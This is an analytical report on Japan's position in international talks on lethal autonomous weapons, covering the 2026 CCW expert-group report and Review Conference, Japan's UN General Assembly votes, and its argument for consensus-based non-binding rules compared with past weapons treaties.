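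Like Japan, the other sponsors of the draft articles were all missing from Brazil's list of states joining the statement, which suggests a difference between two groups of states and not just a Japanese position. An alliance with the United States does not fully explain Japan's absence, since France, Germany and Italy were all on the list. Opposition to a treaty does not fully explain it either, because the statement called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. Japan could have joined and still argued for a political declaration. But Japan did not speak at that meeting, and a government can stay off a joint statement without opposing its content. Britain was also missing, yet its delegate told the same meeting that the CCW was the right forum and urged states to reach a meaningful outcome.

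Japan's comments on the text itself were modest. According to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting that week, its delegate agreed with the general purpose of paragraph 34 but asked for more discussion of how to implement it. This seems to have been the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful LAWS. The delegate supported a French proposal to apply it to weapons "incapable of being used" lawfully, which is close to the wording of the 2023 draft articles. The paragraph would then cover only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, not those that are lawful in some circumstances. Japan also backed a South Korean suggestion to change the verb, without saying what the new verb should be. The dispute over the verb eventually led the Chair to remove the paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

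Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" to paragraph 40. Australia and Singapore wanted the same qualifier in the part about predictability and reliability. The change would make the requirement easier to meet, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and states would have to decide how much predictability is enough. Japan wanted to qualify the requirement rather than delete it, and said it was open to other wording that kept the substance. Delegations later removed the references to predictability and reliability.

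### What Japan welcomed in September

The report the GGE adopted that week calls for states to keep LAWS within a responsible chain of human command and control. According to 日本時事新聞, it also calls for appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and for a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Under the report, states should guard against biased data and AI models and operators who trust the machine too much, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

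The characterisation also changed late in the talks. On 31 August, Brazil warned that a munition aimed at one specific target might search for it for days while conditions on the ground changed. Brazil proposed to exclude a weapon from the characterisation only if the attackers chose the time and circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. The adopted report includes part of this proposal. It excludes weapons for which people determine both the specific target and the timing of the attack.

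Nearly all the measures in the report have a counterpart in the articles that Japan and its partners drafted in 2023. The report and the articles also have similar omissions. The ICRC observed that the group had not agreed on the content of prohibitions and restrictions, and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but is not in the final text. If the ICRC is right, Japan also did not obtain the separate ban on weapons without human involvement that it had sought in 2024.

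Japan was nevertheless pleased. Three days after the adoption, its ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, praised a "remarkable outcome" at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She wanted the talks to stay in the CCW because its parties include "major players", and said that states should work towards "rules that can command consensus", which she argued would make them more effective. She hoped that the conference would enable the GGE to "advance its work", but neither called for nor opposed treaty negotiations.

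### The 2026 Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and had to decide what the GGE would do next. The United States had proposed a non-binding instrument, which it said states could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification. Seven states wanted a protocol within a year and argued that negotiators could resolve the remaining disagreements. According to Løvold, a clear majority initially supported a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028. The table compares these proposals with the decision, using details from 日本時事新聞.

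| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Majority-backed proposal | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
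| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Supporters of a treaty made substantial concessions on the last night. According to Løvold, the proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. States would instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

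The group's 2021 mandate was to "elaborate" only "possible measures", and at their 2023 meeting the parties told it to formulate elements of an instrument. Now it must elaborate the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the elements in the September report. The new text should explain which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states can carry them out, and the group will consider whether the law needs further development. The first session begins on 1 March 2027, and the group's 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus, so Russia, the United States or Japan could block it.

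Japan attended the conference, but 日本時事新聞 found no remarks by Japan in the published documents. The final document does not name the states that objected to particular proposals, and delegations did much of the bargaining in private. It is not known whether Japan supported the majority's protocol, the American proposal or neither.

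## Japan's UN votes and the dispute over a treaty

States vote on the record in the UN General Assembly, unlike in Geneva, and they have voted on a LAWS resolution every year since 2023. Each draft goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, and then to the full Assembly. The table shows the committee votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | Japan's vote |
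|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The Secretary-General should gather states' views and report | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | All states should hold consultations in New York in 2025 | Probably for |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW parties should complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | For, but abstained on this request |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations | Unconfirmed |

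CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* names every state that opposed the 2023 draft in committee or abstained on it, and Japan is not among them. Japan wrote its May 2024 paper in response to the 2023 request. The United Nations reported that the full Assembly adopted the 2024 text with 166 votes in favour. Japan probably voted for it, since it supported similar texts in 2023 and 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the 2024 text led to the first talks on the subject to include all states.

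Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced the committee vote of 29 October 2026. Japan's vote is harder to guess this time because the new draft called for negotiations, and a year earlier Japan had declined to support a milder sentence about them.

### Two abstentions in 2025

The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 draft before it voted on the whole. Japan voted for nine of the paragraphs, abstained on the other two, and voted for the draft as a whole, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

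In one of the two, which is in the preamble, the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on "a legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations. The committee voted 135 to 3, with 14 abstentions, to keep it. A state can note a call without agreeing with it, so Japan was being cautious.

The other paragraph is the request to the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", which passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions. In the United Nations text, the paragraph does not specify that the instrument should be binding. Japan therefore held back from committing to any negotiations, not only to a treaty.

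The roll call does not record Japan's reasons, but Japan seems to have objected to the reference to negotiations, not to discussion outside the CCW. It voted for a paragraph that welcomed the New York consultations and for another that kept LAWS on the Assembly's agenda, both of which the United States opposed. Two weeks earlier, Ichikawa (2025), in *Statement by ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, had told the committee that the GGE "remains the most appropriate venue" for LAWS. That preference cannot explain the second abstention, because the paragraph at issue left the work with the GGE.

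Japan's partners in the 2023 draft articles were divided over the two paragraphs. Australia, Britain, Canada, Czechia and Estonia voted for both, and the United States voted against both. South Korea, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on both, as Japan did, while Poland abstained on the first and supported the second. An alliance with the United States therefore did not determine how a country voted. Most of the American allies that abstained are near Russia, China or North Korea, which fits Japan's emphasis on a "challenging security environment". But Estonia and Finland, which border Russia, voted for both paragraphs.

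Japan's votes in 2025 resemble the position the United States took in 2023. The American delegate supported that year's resolution but said the time was "not right" to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). By 2025 the United States opposed the whole text, but Japan did not.

General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so a yes vote gives a text political support but does not oblige Japan to negotiate or join a treaty. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Campaigners could count Japan among the states that supported a text about future negotiations, but this would be misleading unless they also mentioned that Japan abstained on the paragraph about those negotiations.

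Japan has been keener on the related subject of military AI. The United Nations does not list Japan among the original sponsors of the 2025 LAWS draft, but Japan did co-sponsor a resolution on military AI that the same committee approved by 163 votes to 5. In its 2024 paper, the Government of Japan asks states to keep the two discussions separate. Talks on LAWS are partly about prohibitions, while talks on military AI are mostly about responsible use. AI is already lawful in many systems, such as tools that support commanders' decisions.

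### Japan's case for effective rules

Part III of the May 2024 paper contains Japan's clearest statement on legal form. What the talks should produce, it says, is "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It mentions codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations as ways to make progress. Japan does not set out its reasoning step by step, but the argument seems to run as follows:

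1. *Rules on LAWS work only if militarily advanced states take part.* Japan more or less states this. It says that effective rules must be universal, and that states with advanced technology need to participate.
2. *Those states will take part only if decisions require consensus.* Japan states half of this. It calls consensus "key to ensuring the effectiveness of the rules", but does not say that anyone would leave if the others voted.
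3. *Pressing for a binding form would cost their participation.* Japan does not say this. It is an inference, but without something like it there would be no need to choose between binding rules and effective ones.
4. *Effective rules therefore matter more than binding ones.* Japan states this conclusion outright.

The argument also relies on two meanings of "take part". Japan asks advanced states to participate in the discussions, but the rules will be effective only if those states follow them, and a government could attend every meeting in Geneva for twelve years without changing anything about its weapons.

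### Landmines and cluster munitions

Japan's own record is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules need the military powers to take part. Japan has joined both the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Both bans are binding, and the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither.

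*Statement by ICHIKAWA Tomiko* (Ichikawa, 2024) called Japan a "staunch supporter" of the landmine convention, and Ichikawa presided over the convention's annual meeting a year later. In fiscal 2024, Japan provided more than 73 million dollars in support for action against mines and cluster munitions across 28 countries and regions. This level of support suggests that Japan thinks such treaties can be effective without the major powers.

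The evidence on how the landmine ban affects states outside it is mixed. India told the First Committee in 2023 that it still needed mines to defend its long borders. However, it supported the aim of a world without them, attended the convention's meetings as an observer and had suspended exports, which suggests the ban has some influence on it. But India also said that it had stopped producing undetectable mines, as required by a CCW protocol that states had agreed by consensus. That protocol is weaker than the ban, but it bound a large military power that the ban did not, much as Japan's argument would predict.

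Japan could also reply that landmines are a poor comparison. Armies mostly lay mines to defend ground they hold, so China's mines are little threat to Japan, but its autonomous drones or missiles could be a serious threat. China's acceptance of the same limits therefore matters more to Japan for autonomous weapons than for mines. Treaties that rivals have not joined can also lose members when a threat grows. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine convention because they feared Russia.

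This reply works much better against a broad treaty that would take useful weapons away from Japan's forces than against a narrow one. Japan did not make its pledge conditional on what China or Russia do. A treaty that banned only the weapons in the pledge would not prevent Japan from building any weapon it now intends to build, though it would take away Japan's freedom to change its mind.

Japan has not joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and neither has any nuclear-armed state. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. Its decisions on the three treaties suggest that it considers how much its own security depends on a weapon, as well as whether major powers have joined.

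### What consensus delivers

Statements by Russia and the United States in 2023 are good evidence that the military powers prefer consensus. Russia called the GGE the "only and best forum" for LAWS and insisted on consensus, while the United States said it would not support a parallel process. Neither threatened to ignore rules made elsewhere, but Japan can reasonably expect both to stay away from talks in which others could outvote them.

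The value of their presence is less clear. In the same 2023 statement, Russia opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using LAWS. Because decisions require consensus, Russia can take part without risking an outcome it dislikes, as the 2026 Review Conference showed, so its participation does not indicate that it would accept rules.

Japan's best answer is the GGE report of September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), from the French news agency AFP, reported that nearly 130 countries, including Russia and the United States, had agreed on the text, and called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

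But the same report also counts against Japan, because its content was weakened even though it was not a treaty. It no longer mentions predictability and reliability, which Japan's 2024 paper had called a prerequisite for human judgement. Japan could respond that Russia and the United States bargained hard because they expected the report to become the draft of a treaty, and that they would accept more in a text that everyone had agreed would stay voluntary. This is plausible, and the American proposal for a non-binding instrument might have tested it. But the two countries may also object to the rules themselves.

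Earlier negotiations cast doubt on the idea that the major powers will stay out of a treaty because it is binding. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted by consensus a binding protocol against blinding laser weapons, before the weapons were in wide use. The United States, Russia and China all joined it. The protocol supports Japan's faith in consensus, but it also shows that these states will accept a binding ban if they find what it forbids acceptable. But they gave up little, because blinding lasers had limited military value. Autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon, so a comparable agreement on LAWS would probably have to be narrow.

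The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional arms, is a harder case for Japan. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, and the General Assembly then adopted it by vote. Japan joined, and Ichikawa told the First Committee in 2025 that Japan would promote the treaty, particularly in Asia and the Pacific. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so adopting the treaty by majority vote did not permanently keep out every major power.

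The vote did leave the Arms Trade Treaty without the full support of some states. Ten years later, Cuba still complained that states had adopted the treaty prematurely and without consensus, and dissociated itself from every reference to it in the committee's resolutions. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify. Japan evidently thinks the treaty is worth having despite this incomplete support, though it might say that this is what it wants to avoid with LAWS.

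### A conference called by majority

Under Article 8 of the CCW, supporters of a treaty can get around the veto on starting negotiations. Any party may propose a new protocol on a type of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the convention's depositary, then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, he must convene one and invite all states, including those outside the CCW.

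A majority of the CCW's parties is 65, so the 70 that Human Rights Watch counted in favour of negotiations would in principle be enough. But the proposal would fail if six of them withheld support. Some may not want to force negotiations on Russia and the United States, and some may prefer to wait for the GGE's report in 2028.

On the most natural reading of Article 8, a majority could open negotiations, but a single state could probably still block the resulting protocol. The article requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980.

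This weakens the argument that negotiations would threaten participation. Russia would give up little by attending the conference, since it could argue against every article and keep its veto. Even if it let a protocol pass, it would not have to join. Going by its 2024 paper, Japan would probably object that a conference called over the protests of the main military powers would harden their opposition and might end the work of the GGE. A boycott is a real risk, and it would leave the supporters with a text that binds only themselves. But that risk would come from holding the conference in defiance of those states, whether or not the text is binding. Japan could oppose Article 8 and still tell the GGE that it would accept a binding protocol if consensus emerged.

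### What campaigners ask for

Stop Killer Robots demands a treaty from governments in general. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it introduced the result by highlighting the call to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Japan had abstained on that request. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots had welcomed the New York consultations because they included all states.

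The coalition and Japan both want wide participation, but Japan is worried about losing states with advanced weapons, while the coalition is worried about excluding the more than sixty UN members that do not belong to the CCW. Many of these are poorer countries that are unlikely to build autonomous weapons but could have them used on their territory. If effective rules must be universal, as Japan says, these states have to accept them too. Japan's argument is a good reason to keep Russia and the United States involved, but it does not explain why their absence would be worse than that of a third of the UN's members.

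Some Japanese organisations have campaigned for a treaty from early on. The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, which helps landmine victims and supports mine clearance, sat on Stop Killer Robots' first steering committee. Its work on landmines gives it a practical reason to think treaties can be effective even when major powers have not joined them.

Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement based in Tokyo, issued a statement on 23 July 2026, ahead of the Review Conference. It called for the urgent creation of an international regulatory framework for autonomous weapons and, above all, a comprehensive ban on systems designed to select and engage human targets. The movement warned that such weapons could make governments more willing to use force. In the passage in World Tribune (2026), the newspaper of its American branch, the movement addresses these demands to the whole world and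 does not single out the Japanese government.

The proposed ban differs from Japan's position mainly in what it would forbid. Like the ICRC's proposal, it would forbid a sentry gun that picks out soldiers by itself. The draft articles Japan co-sponsored would allow such a gun under certain conditions. Japan and Soka Gakkai could therefore disagree about the gun even if they agreed on whether the rules should be binding.
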